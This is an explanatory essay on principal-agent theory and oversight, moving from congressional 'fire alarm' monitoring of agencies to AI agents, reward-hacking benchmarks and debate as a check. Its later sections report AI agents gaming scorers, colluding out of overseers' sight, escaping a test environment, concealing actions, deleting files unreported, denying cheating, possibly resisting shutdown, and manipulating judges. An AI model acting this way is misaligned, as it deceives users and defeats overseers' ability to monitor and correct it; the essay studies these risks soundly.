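| Always, after the decision | 8 | 13 | 10 | Y |
| Half the time, after the decision | 8 | 13 | 5 | X and Y |
| Half the time, before the decision | 4 | 6.5 | 5 | Y |
| Always, before the decision | 0 | 0 | 10 | Neither |

The same penalties can encourage more honesty when a committee hears from both the foundries and the union before a rule takes effect than when it learns the truth years later.

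### Four conditions for learning

Lupia and McCubbins identify four conditions that can help a principal learn from an alarm. Apart from a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient, and strengthening any of them never reduces what she can learn. If all four are absent, she learns nothing from the alarm, and if she also lacks the resources to inspect, delegation amounts to abdication.

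**Costly action.** If making a proposal costs an agency $100, it will propose only changes worth at least $100 to it. The principal can then infer that a proposed change matters to the agency, but not whether it would be good for her. Under a 1976 law on toxic substances, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency had to propose testing requirements for a chemical before it could write a rule restricting that chemical. An agency with a limited budget will do that work only for a chemical it cares about. Suing an agency is also expensive, so a lawsuit is better evidence of a serious grievance than a letter is. But a higher cost also discourages useful proposals and complaints, and it deters a rich company less than a poor one.

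**The penalty for lying** is often a lost reputation. Thousands of groups compete for a few minutes with a member of Congress, and a lobbyist who misleads her may not get another meeting. The penalty can be small and uncertain, as long as someone has a chance of catching the liar and is willing to punish him. It works best on people who expect to deal with Congress again. A town that fights a single regulation and never returns has little reputation to lose.

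**Shared preferences.** A principal can believe an alarm-raiser if she is certain that he wants the same outcome as she does. If she is certain that he wants the opposite, and nothing else keeps him honest, she should disregard what he says. If she is unsure, she should give his message more weight the more likely he is to share her preferences. Relying on shared preferences is risky if she misjudges him, as the dust example showed, so Lupia and McCubbins recommend combining it with penalties and verification.

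A verifier helps the principal by telling it the truth and by making lies less likely to succeed. With a sufficiently reliable verifier, the principal can trust an alarm even if whoever raised it has no reputation to protect, has spent nothing to raise it and wants a different outcome from the principal. Lupia and McCubbins suggest that legislators create verifiers by encouraging opponents to check each other's claims, which should work best on issues that many informed groups care about. The Government Accountability Office, which works permanently for Congress, can also serve as a verifier.

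Lupia and McCubbins find these conditions throughout American law, in rules on evidence, rights to sue and the duties of auditors. In *Who Controls?* they conclude that ordinary legislators in the United States can learn more about what their agents are doing than those in Britain or Japan can. This shows that Congress can make alarms credible, but not how often its members tell true alarms from false ones.

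### What alarm-raisers want

In *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, a comment published alongside the original article, the political scientist Kathleen Bawn (1994) accepts the logic of Lupia and McCubbins's model but questions the preferences they assign to the people who raise alarms. In one of their illustrations, these people's preferences lie between those of Congress and the agency. Bawn argues that in regulation, Congress and the agency will almost always be more moderate than the groups that complain to them, because those groups gain or lose most from a rule, while legislators have to please varied constituents and agencies face pressure from several sides.

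This greatly affects what Congress can learn. Suppose the existing dust rule is 2, Congress wants 4, the foundries want 0 and the union wants 10. Whether the agency proposes 5 or 9, the foundries will call the proposal worse than the existing rule and the union will call it better. Congress would like a proposal of 5 and dislike one of 9, but it can't tell which it has been offered from these messages alone.

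Bawn adds that Congress usually knows what such groups want. It is more likely to be unsure what the current air-quality standards achieve than how strict the Sierra Club or the National Coal Association would like the standards to be. That knowledge helps Congress judge unexpected statements. If the foundries admit that they could accept a rule of 5, Congress has good reason to believe them. Bawn concludes that the model's predictions are only as good as its assumptions about who wants what.

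Cameron and Gordon reach a similar conclusion about voters, who rely on others to tell them how well elected officials are doing. They compare three sources of alarms. A neutral source, such as an ideal newspaper, reports whatever it finds. An electoral challenger wants to make the official look bad, and an activist wants a particular policy whatever the facts. One of their examples is the civil engineers' trade association, which can be expected to give the country's bridges and roads a failing grade. It would give the same warning even if they were sound, so a voter learns nothing from the warning without further evidence and would learn more if the engineers stayed silent.

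If voters can't check what they hear, they can learn from the neutral source but not from the challenger or the activist. If they can check the evidence with almost no effort, they can learn from all three, because a document showing that a bridge failed its inspection is just as informative when an enemy of the mayor produces it. A hostile source will still hold back evidence that helps the mayor, but voters who understand the source's motives can allow for that and treat silence as mildly good news about the mayor.

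### Complaints from only one side

Even if every alarm is true, an agency may behave badly when people complain about only one kind of mistake. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) studies how officials who grant benefits such as welfare payments or permission to immigrate respond when clients report only wrongful refusals. *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* (Chicago Booth, 2005), a summary of this work, points out that a guilty suspect has no reason to report the police officer who failed to arrest him.

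Suppose an official's evidence about a client is right 80 per cent of the time, and it suggests that he should refuse her a benefit. His superiors investigate every complaint, because in Prendergast's model all complaints are justified, and they also check 20 per cent of the cases in which he grants the benefit. If he refuses, there is a 20 per cent chance that he is wrong, in which case the client will complain and his superiors will find the mistake. If he grants the benefit, there is an 80 per cent chance that he is wrong, but his superiors check only a fifth of these cases, so the chance that they catch him in a mistake is 16 per cent. An official who mainly wants to stay out of trouble will therefore grant the benefit.

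His superiors can make honesty safer for him by checking more of the cases nobody has complained about and investigating fewer complaints, even though they know every complaint is justified. If the cost of investigating rises with the square of the share of cases investigated, they should investigate 95 per cent of complaints and 24 per cent of grants. For a less competent official, who is right only 60 per cent of the time, the best shares are 79 per cent of complaints and 53 per cent of grants. They should investigate a smaller share of complaints about him because he has more reason to fear that an honest refusal will turn out to be wrong.

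Prendergast shows that under this arrangement, superiors investigate more cases on average but correct fewer mistakes than they would, with the same investigation costs, if they could ignore the official's temptation to give in. Clients are also worse off, because superiors pass over some wrongful refusals and look harder for wrongful grants. As evidence of the temptation, Prendergast cites press reports that American tax investigations fell sharply after Congress increased its oversight of the tax authority, because auditors feared for their jobs.

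Prendergast argues that the problem is built into the work agencies do. If clients wanted only what they ought to have, society could let them choose for themselves instead of having an official decide. Complaints are therefore least reliable where people most need officials. *Consumers and Agency Problems* (Prendergast, 2002) finds that restricting clients' ability to complain may even be efficient. The argument fits benefits and permits better than it fits a dust rule, because foundry workers have a reason to object when OSHA is too lenient with their employers. But because silicosis develops slowly, they may object much later than employers would to a rule that was too strict.

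Officials may also avoid whichever mistake is easier to prove. In one case of Cameron and Gordon's model, an official thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that he should act. If he wrongly acts, a hostile challenger has a 60 per cent chance of finding proof of the mistake. If he wrongly does nothing, the chance is only 20 per cent. Acting therefore carries an 18 per cent risk of public embarrassment (30 per cent of 60 per cent), compared with 14 per cent for doing nothing (70 per cent of 20 per cent). So he does nothing, even though he believes that acting would probably be better for the public.

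A drug regulator may be in this position. Patients harmed by a dangerous drug can often identify it, but those who die waiting for a useful one may never have heard of it. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* (Lohmann and Hopenhayn, 1998) argues more generally that regulation becomes biased and inconsistent when politicians oversee a complicated subject with simple tools and crude information from the media, interest groups and unhappy constituents. On this view, a regulator that overreacts to a famous accident and neglects a less publicized danger may have judged the odds of both correctly and be responding sensibly to the alarms its overseers are likely to hear.

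### True alarms that come too often

American federal courts of appeals usually decide cases in panels of three judges. A higher court can review their rulings but has time for only a few, and a dissent by one judge can alert it that the other two ruled wrongly. *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* (Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, 2014) models these dissents as fire alarms. In the model, dissenters never raise a false alarm, because the higher court learns the facts when it reviews a case and would uphold a correct ruling. But a judge who dissents too often can still make the alarm less effective.

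For example, suppose courts rate police searches from 0 (barely intrusive) to 1 (extremely intrusive). The higher court would disallow only searches above 0.8, while the two judges in the panel's majority would disallow all searches. The higher court therefore disagrees with the majority about every search from 0 to 0.8, most strongly about the mildest ones. It also has other work, so nobody on the panel knows whether it will have time to review a given case.

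If the third judge dissents only over very mild searches, the higher court knows that a dissent means a serious error. If she dissents over every search below 0.8, her dissent could also mean a trivial error, so the higher court has less reason to review the case. The majority knows this, so it follows the higher court's wishes less often. The following figures use the values in Beim and colleagues' illustration and assume that cases are spread evenly along the scale.

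| The third judge's practice | Disputed cases in which the majority follows the higher court | Chance that a dissent leads to review |
|---|---|---|
| Never dissents | 27% | – |
| Dissents only over searches below 0.44 | 55% | 36% |
| Dissents over every search below 0.8 | 35% | 26% |

The selective judge's threat to dissent is enough to make the majority follow the higher court in every case below 0.44, so she never has to carry it out. Above that point the majority would rather risk a review, so threatening to dissent there achieves nothing and makes her other threats less credible.

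Even a judge who agrees entirely with the higher court, and cares as much about its workload, will dissent too often. She decides after the majority has ruled, when one more dissent seems worthwhile, and ignores how a habit of dissenting affects the way the majority rules. The ally principle therefore fails for alarm-raisers in this model, because the higher court would do better with a judge whose views are closer than its own to the majority's. Some judges are aware of the danger, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, who warned in 1990 against "crying wolf too often".

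Some evidence suggests that courts consider who is dissenting and when. LSE's *Judicial dissents from ideological allies in lower court cases are more likely* (2015) summarises a study of requests for all the judges of an appeals court to rehear a panel's case. A dissent of the kind the theory treats as whistleblowing raised the chance of a rehearing by about 46 percentage points when the panel's politics were far from those of the full court, and by about three when they were close. Dissents by judges who usually agreed with the panel's majority were also more likely to succeed. These results fit the idea that a dissent matters more when it is a sign of serious disobedience, but they do not test whether frequent dissents make panels less obedient.

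### Who checks the verifier?

Lupia and McCubbins's verifier either reveals the exact truth or reveals nothing, and it appears with a fixed probability, regardless of what anyone else does. Lupia and McCubbins acknowledge that they assumed the verifier exists and that real legislators would have to create one, which may be difficult. An ordinary alarm-raiser can fill this role only if he has no reason to lie, either because he faces a large penalty for lying or because everyone knows that he and the first alarm-raiser want different outcomes.

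A penalty deters the verifier from lying if somebody else can expose him, but that person needs a reason to be honest too. Relying on opponents is more promising because, in Cameron and Gordon's model, voters eventually see all the available evidence if a challenger can publish proof of an official's failures and the official can publish proof of his successes.

But this works only if the two sides are opposed on the matter at issue. If the challenger is instead an activist, an official may adopt the activist's favourite policy even though he suspects it is wrong. If the policy fails, neither wants to publish the proof. The union and the foundries might also agree to keep quiet about a dangerous process if exposing it would close the plant and put the workers out of work. A legislator who saw them fighting over wages could easily assume that each would report the other.

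An honest verifier can still be mistaken. In the example at the start, the committee received 190 false alarms along with 50 true ones. Suppose it acts only when a second source confirms the alarm, and that this source also detects every violation but wrongly objects to 20 per cent of proper decisions. If the two sources err independently, both will object to only 38 proper decisions, and 57 per cent of the confirmed alarms will be true. If both rely on the same faulty dust measurements, they will make the same 190 mistakes, and the share of true alarms will still be 21 per cent, although the committee will probably have more confidence in the confirmed alarms.

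Independent verifiers are hard to find in a technical field. Someone checking a claim about silica needs to know nearly as much as the person who made it, and the people who know that much have often trained together, read the same studies and worked for the same few employers.

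## Whether a more capable agent is a worse one

A senator who cannot judge a claim about silica can ask a toxicologist who knows as much as OSHA's do. If an AI system knew more than any toxicologist, no human could do that job, so delegation seems to become more dangerous as agents become more capable. The economist Robin Hanson disagrees, using the same kind of principal-agent theory that political scientists apply to agencies.

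### Christiano's fear and Hanson's answer

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how people might lose control of AI without a sudden revolt. Machine learning works best on goals that someone can measure quickly. AI systems running a police force might therefore drive down complaints while giving the public a false sense of security, and AI advisers might convince investors that their money was doing good when it was not. Some systems might also come to seek influence, as corrupt officials do, and learn to pass the tests people set them. People would gradually lose the ability to change course, and eventually many systems might fail at once.

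In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse*, Hanson (2019) reads this as a claim that AI agents will serve their principals so badly that the principals end up far worse off. His answer depends on agency rent, which is what an agent earns beyond the pay needed to get the agent to do the job, because the principal and rival agents cannot see everything the agent knows and does.

Suppose a foundry owner wants to hire an engineer to repair a dust collector. The repair is worth $2,000 to her and is equally likely to take 10 hours or 20. The engineer would work for $50 an hour and can tell at a glance how long the job will take, but she can't. He would refuse the longer job if she offered $500, so she does better to offer $1,000. When the job is short, he gets $500 more than he needed to accept it. This extra payment, called his rent, averages $250 across the two cases, and she still gains $1,000 by hiring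 him.

Hanson thinks rents and losses probably grow roughly in proportion to how much agents do. If the repair were worth twice as much and took twice as long, the engineer's average rent would double to $500, but the owner's gain would double too. The principal would end up worse off than before only if the losses grew much faster than the benefits.

Hanson knows of nothing in the large academic literature on agency to suggest that delegation gets harder when agents are smarter. Researchers have found that it gets harder when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when results are a less reliable sign of effort, when agents are hard to replace, and when they can easily coordinate. Most of their models assume perfectly rational agents and typically predict only modest losses. Hanson suggests that if intelligence were the problem, these models should predict larger losses.

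Hanson also imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to run the kingdom. He thinks it far from obvious that more capable ministers would leave the child worse off, and suspects the child would be better off. An incompetent treasurer can ruin a kingdom without meaning to. Hanson accepts that AI may be different, but thinks the people who say so have to show it. He adds that even a severe problem would not justify working on it so long before anyone knows what powerful AI will look like. That argument is weaker now that companies delegate work to AI agents every day.

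### What agency models take for granted

A perfectly rational agent in these models only chooses what is best for himself from a list of actions that an economist has written down. The engineer in the example can overcharge, but he can't forge the deeds to the foundry, because forgery isn't on the list. The principal is usually perfectly rational too, and she knows everything on the list. The models therefore cover differences in what the two sides know and want, and very few include a principal who reasons less well than her agent. Since hardly anyone has looked for an effect of superior intelligence, the lack of such a finding is only weak evidence that there is no effect.

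Most models also assume that courts will enforce any contract, or that the agent will respect the principal's limits. A cap on an agency's discretion works because a judge can strike down a rule that exceeds it. A very capable AI system might get around its limits, and a model that assumes the limits hold cannot be used to estimate how likely that is.

Economists could add to their model a disastrous action that the principal has not thought of. The model would then predict a disaster only because they had put one in, and it would still be uncertain whether such an action exists. Hanson could fairly reply that human principals often overlook things and mostly survive. That is some evidence, but it comes from experience with agents whose abilities are close to the principals' own.

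These models also leave out the main loss Christiano describes. He does not think his scenario requires unusually large rents. AI agents might earn ordinary rents, save them, and eventually have more influence over the future than people do. The harm would come from how they used that influence. Agency models can estimate the rents an agent takes, but they don't cover what it later does with them.

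So Christiano's argument also requires AI agents to earn rents, and competition may keep those rents low. If two engineers could both see that the repair was easy, each would undercut the other until the price fell to about $500 and the rent disappeared. AI systems are easy to copy, so many could compete for each job, provided the copies don't collude.

Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, replies to Hanson with examples of child monarchs. Edward V of England was twelve when his "protector", Richard III, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Adult rulers have been overthrown in the same way. Armstrong argues that economists find modest losses because they study places where strong institutions punish the worst betrayals. On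 this view, Hanson's conclusion applies to AI only if institutions or rivals can restrain AI systems as well.

These examples are a biased sample. As one reader of Armstrong's post pointed out, a list of deposed children leaves out every regent who governed well and then stepped aside. The reader suggested comparing how often advisers depose child rulers with how often they depose adult ones. If the rates were similar, the gap in ability between ruler and adviser might not matter much. Neither Armstrong nor the reader had the figures.

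Another reader pointed out that Hanson asks whether abler agents are worse on average, while Christiano's fear would be justified if only some of them went badly wrong. If 1,000 kingdoms each have a minister with an independent one in 1,000 chance of seizing power, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one minister will do so, even though most of the kingdoms might be richer for having able ministers. A coup in one kingdom doesn't affect the other 999, but a powerful AI system that seized control in one place might affect the rest.

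### Better informed, better at hiding, wider in reach

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "capable", which can mean at least three things.

A more capable agent is usually good for the principal if "more capable" means better informed. In the earlier model of discretion, when the agent has a bias of 0.3 and full discretion, the principal's loss is 0.423 if he knows no more than she does, but only 0.090 if he knows everything. Hanson's child monarch benefits in this way from a treasurer who understands grain prices.

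An agent who is better at hiding things is worse for the principal, because the fewer of his lies come to light, the larger the penalty needed to deter them. Hanson lists hidden knowledge and hidden actions among the things that make delegation harder. He says that smarter agents are no more problematic "all else equal", but all else may not be equal with AI. A system much more intelligent than its overseers could probably hide more from them. It might also be harder to replace and better at coordinating with other systems, both of which Hanson lists too.

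An agent with wider reach can act in more ways and in more situations, which can help or harm the principal. A regent who commands the army can defend a child king or depose him. Richard III could depose the young Edward V without being cleverer than the boy's other advisers, because he already held the power that a protector needed.

### Delegating some decisions or all of them

Herrmann and colleagues make these distinctions precise by separating an agent's accuracy, alignment and reach. They first ask when a principal should be willing to let an agent decide for her, whatever the decision is. If the two have the same values, she should be willing only if she trusts his beliefs completely. This means that whenever she learns that he expects something to be worth at least a certain amount, she comes to expect it to be worth at least that much too.

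The requirement is even harder to meet if the principal and agent may have different values. The theorem states that the principal should be willing to delegate every decision only if the agent shares every preference she would have between actions if she knew exactly what he believes and wants. This amounts to near-perfect alignment. The proof assumes that the agent is certain of his own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible actions is wide enough.

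The wide range matters because, if the principal and agent would still disagree about even one pair of actions, someone could construct a decision that depended only on that pair. The principal would do better to make that decision herself, but if she has delegated everything, the agent will make it.

A principal who delegates only some decisions can keep those where the disagreement would hurt her. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, she thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent, while the agent always forecasts either 60 or 40 per cent. She believes he is far too cautious, and that it always rains when he says 60 and never when he says 40. He would turn down a bet that costs 90 cents and pays $1 if it rains, even when his forecast is 60. She would accept the bet if she knew that forecast, but without it she would turn the bet down too. Whatever the bet costs, she never does worse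 by letting him decide than by deciding without his forecast, even though they disagree about some bets.

Whether to delegate can depend on how much the agent controls. Suppose a foundry manager saves $100 on average each time she makes a decision about electricity. An AI agent is better informed, but it aims only to lower the bill. As long as it controls only the lights and timers, each of its decisions leaves her $300 better off on average, after allowing for the inconvenience, so she should delegate.

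She then gives it access to the whole plant. About once in 1,000 decisions, it can now save electricity by switching off the dust extraction while people are working, and it does so because it gives no weight to their health. If the injuries and fines cost $1 million each time, they add an average of $1,000 to the cost of each decision.

| Who decides | Usual gain per decision | How often the extraction goes off | Average result per decision |
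|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | $100 | Never | $100 |
| AI with access to lights and timers | $300 | Never | $300 |
| The same AI with access to the whole plant | $300 | 1 in 1,000 | −$700 |
| A better-informed AI with access to the whole plant | $600 | 1 in 1,000 | −$400 |
| A better-informed AI that also finds more harmful shortcuts | $600 | 1 in 500 | −$1,400 |

On these figures, Hanson and Armstrong could both be right. With the same access, the better-informed agent does less damage than the less informed one, but either is disastrous if it can reach the whole plant. If greater ability also helps the agent find harmful shortcuts, the more capable agent is worse.

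The manager doesn't need perfect alignment. She could give the first AI access to the whole plant if it switched off the extraction less than once in 5,000 decisions, or the better-informed AI if it did so less than once in 2,000. But she may not know how often either AI would do it. Even at once in 1,000 decisions, which is too often for either AI, there is a 90 per cent chance that it won't happen in the first 100. Herrmann and colleagues similarly warn that principals can learn less from trial and error as the stakes rise.

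They also show that an agent's wider reach can make up for poor alignment. If the agent's worst option is better for the principal than her own best option, she gains by delegating even if he is trying to harm her.

### What restrains officials

OSHA's inspectors want to be paid and promoted, and most of them would hate to be named in a critical report. Legislators rely on these motives when they threaten a budget or call a hearing. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that any of the usual ways of governing human agents would work well on AI agents.

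A bonus, for example, gives an AI agent no reason to work harder unless someone has trained it to value money. A developer could train it to care about its own finances, but that would give it interests that compete with its user's, which is the problem bonuses are supposed to solve. Kolt adds that incentives may address the wrong problem, because AI agents often do harm through incompetence, as when a customer service agent gets a company's policy wrong.

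More recent evidence suggests that incompetence is only part of the problem. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and took steps to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. Concealment is hard to explain as incompetence. The catalogue can't show how common such behaviour is, because it includes only cases that somebody noticed.

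Speed makes monitoring harder. An AI agent might make 1,000 decisions in an afternoon, as many as OSHA made in a year in the earlier example. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast thought slow rule-making helped Congress because those affected could object before a rule took effect. An agent that acts within seconds gives them no chance to object unless its developer or user builds in a delay. AI agents can also create other agents to help them, which lengthens the chain of delegation. Kolt also notes that human oversight is awkwardly circular, because companies build these systems to do better than people and then ask people to check them. Other AI systems could do some of the checking, but they may have the same faults.

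Punishment deters AI agents less than human ones. Many human agents stay honest because a principal could dismiss them, sue them or damage their reputations. A system that does not value its freedom or reputation has no reason to fear prison or disgrace, so Lupia and McCubbins's penalty for lying would deter it much less. A company can shut an AI agent down, but this may be expensive if its business depends on the agent, and a capable agent might resist. Kolt points out that training an agent to value its own freedom, so that the threat of a shutdown would deter it, would also give it a reason to resist one. Penalties might work better on the companies that make AI systems, which do care about fines and their reputations.

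Human agencies also consist of many people, any of whom may refuse an order or talk to a reporter. An agency head who wanted to hide a study of dangerous dust would need the scientists who wrote it, the lawyers who reviewed it and probably a few clerks to keep quiet. A company can run thousands of copies of one AI model, but if one copy would go along with a plan like this, the others probably would too.

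Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated during a cybersecurity test on which they were supposed to work in isolation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents in the test also escaped from their closed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. If 1,200 government officials had coordinated like this, at least one would very likely have told a supervisor.

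### What developers can do that legislatures cannot

On the other hand, Kolt accepts that AI agents are in some ways easier to observe than people. A developer can record everything an agent does and test an exact copy of it before anyone relies on it. If the copy behaves well in 3,000 separate trials, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 trials under those conditions. The Senate can't test a nominee for head of OSHA this way. Developers can also examine a model's internal workings, retrain it or go back to an earlier version.

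These advantages belong mostly to the developer, but the principal is often someone else. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, points out that a principal can normally redesign an agent's incentives and monitoring, whereas a business that buys access to a commercial model cannot change how the vendor trained it. The business is like a congressional committee that can question an agency but has no say over its budget, staff or statute.

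Park tested models on 20 business decisions, each with two defensible options, and found that Meta's Llama was much less able after alignment training to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The vendor may want some of this rigidity, because it also makes the model harder to talk into doing harm. But a business may then be unable to correct a model whose priorities differ from its own.

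A drawback of copying is that a flaw missed in 3,000 trials is present in every copy of the model, whereas one bad OSHA inspector affects only the plants he visits.

### Do stronger models cheat more?

If more capable agents were generally less faithful, comparisons of weaker and stronger AI models might already show it. *Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) is an early comparison of this kind. It tested agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a simple online shopping task in which the agent's aims could conflict with the customer's. Both sometimes overrode what the customer wanted. The weaker model, GPT-3.5, adjusted its behaviour more subtly to how much the customer could see, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its earlier training. Two models are too few to show a trend, and both are now very old.

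Later studies have mostly measured reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's checks while defeating its purpose. One experiment by Palisade Research suggested that more capable models do this more often. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts that the researchers told models to win at chess against a program they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 36 per cent of its runs, and its later o3 did so in 88 per cent.

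Newer tests have not shown that pattern. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for five newer models on cybersecurity tasks. According to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 per cent of its 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent. The differences among these three are small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 9.1 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. CyberScoop reported that AISI found no relation between cheating and capability, and that its researchers blamed developers' training methods.

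Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models and reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

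| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating doesn't simply rise with capability here. Some of the strongest models cheat least, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less often than its predecessor, Opus 5. The four models whose weights are public, which are generally weaker than the leading closed ones, cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent of runs. The exact ranking is uncertain, because the margin of error for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

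The tracker shows that a developer can make a very capable model that rarely cheats on such tests. This supports Hanson against anyone who thinks that more intelligent agents must be less faithful. The tracker does not show that capability itself makes models more honest, because the companies with the strongest models may also put the most work into training them not to cheat, and its results cannot separate the two effects.

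But a model that rarely cheats can still do a lot of harm. GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least, also has exceptionally wide reach. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that, with its safeguards against hacking switched off, the model solved the institute's hardest attack exercise so far, against a simulated company network in which the designers had deliberately left no way in. If people trust such a model with a million tasks and it cheats in 0.8 per cent of them, it will cheat 8,000 times. A model that cheats at ten times that rate but gets only 10,000 tasks will cheat 800 times, and will probably do less damage each time. The institute's researchers had warned in July that the problem could get worse even if the rate of cheating stayed the same.

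### What the tests cannot show

A test counts only the cheating that the testers detect. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that researchers usually rely on people or AI judges to spot it, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks and automatically records whether a model uses them. This works well for the planted loopholes, but a more capable model may find others.

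A fall in measured cheating could therefore mean that models have become more honest or that they have become better at hiding it. Congress has the same difficulty when it hears no complaints about an agency. Asking the model is not a reliable way to find out. In the tests of July 2026, models often failed to admit that they had cheated, and when a user challenged them, they called the cheating wrong less than half the time. According to 茄子, the institute could not catch every case by reading the models' chains of thought either.

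Models may also behave differently in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 per cent of those that saw the checker accept a teammate's cheat cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. A model that passes a test on its own may therefore fail when a company runs hundreds of copies together, as companies increasingly do.

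All these results come from systems whose work people can still check, at least with effort. Testers might not recognise cheating by a much stronger system, and the system might be able to tell that it was being tested. It would also have opportunities that no one could safely include in a test, so even a long record of honest work on minor tasks would not show how it would act with much more power.

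## Who could raise the alarm about an AI agent

A foundry manager who lets an AI agent run her plant can't follow everything it does, just as Congress can't follow everything an OSHA inspector does. She might hear of trouble from another AI system that reviews the agent's work, from the people it affects, from an employee of the company that built it, or from an outside organisation that tests it. Whoever raises the alarm has to notice the harm, and the manager needs a reason to believe the report. Lupia and McCubbins's four conditions for trusting an alarm (costly action, a penalty for lying, shared preferences and verification) also apply here, but some are harder to meet when a machine raises the alarm.

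Only other AI systems could read everything that a busy agent does, but their complaints are less informative because they are cheap to run. A company that sues OSHA shows that it cares about the dust limit by spending money on the lawsuit, whereas a model can write a thousand objections for a few dollars. The manager also can't assume that the reviewing model shares her goals, because if developers could guarantee that, they could have guaranteed it for the agent. That leaves penalties and verification as ways to make the complaints trustworthy, and researchers have tried to get these by setting models against each other.

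### Debate and critique

In critique, one model looks for faults in another's work and reports them to whoever judges it. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and reply to each other, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. If developers reward only the winner during training, a debater loses its reward when its opponent exposes a false claim. Each model then serves as the other's verifier, even if neither shares the judge's goals.

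Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to align AI systems stronger than humans. Part of their argument comes from the theory of computation. Suppose the judge wants to know whether White can force a win from a chess position. She can't search every line of play, but if two perfect players finish the game, she only has to check who won. In the same way, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only short calculations could settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which includes many problems that would probably take her far too long to solve alone.

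The first experiment in "AI safety via debate" used a judge that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent when two debating programs chose them. The paper left open whether debate would work with human judges, especially on moral questions where the judge is biased.

Later experiments with ordinary language gave mixed results. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a 2022 study found that debate did not make judges more accurate, but a 2023 study using the same set of reading questions found that it did. The 2023 researchers thought their debates worked better because they were longer and the judge could ask questions. Their judges also couldn't read the story at all, so they had more to learn from the debaters.

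In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models read a story and debate questions about it before judges who had not read it. Human judges answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent without any help. Weaker models as judges reached 76 per cent, up from 48. Part of these gains may come from debaters quoting passages that the judges hadn't seen. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), when the debaters had no such private information, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly.

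A toxicologist can inform a senator by quoting a study she hasn't read. Quoting it won't help if she already has the study in front of her and can't follow the statistics. An overseer of a much more capable AI agent will often have the relevant information but be unable to understand it, and an experiment that only hides a text from the judge doesn't reproduce this problem.

AI models that check other models' work have raised both useful alarms and false ones. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to find bugs in code written by other models. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that did not exist. People working with the model found about as many bugs as it found alone, and reported fewer false ones.

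### Debates before weaker judges

Three studies from 2026 tested judges weaker than the debaters. One of them, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used subjects in which researchers can check the answers afterwards. It compared debate with showing the judge only the answer, and with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer. Debate helped the weaker judge tell correct answers from incorrect ones. According to the paper, earlier experiments may have made consultancy look worse than it is by forcing the consultant to defend answers it would not have endorsed. The study did not test whether training by debate produces honest systems.

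*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied what happens when a judge's verdicts also train the debaters. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the grading instead of a person. When a model called Alice argued alone, it learned to influence the judge through impersonation and remarks such as "The judge is convinced". The researchers then added a critic called Bob, and in another version they also let Alice reply.

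When Alice could not reply to Bob, a weakened judge was much less reliable than the standard judge, and Bob could easily sway it. With her reply, the weakened judge came close to the accuracy the standard judge had reached without it. Its reliability still declined during training, about as fast as the standard judge's and from a lower starting point. An extra round of argument can therefore make up for some weakness in the judge, but the debaters still gradually learned to win without being right.

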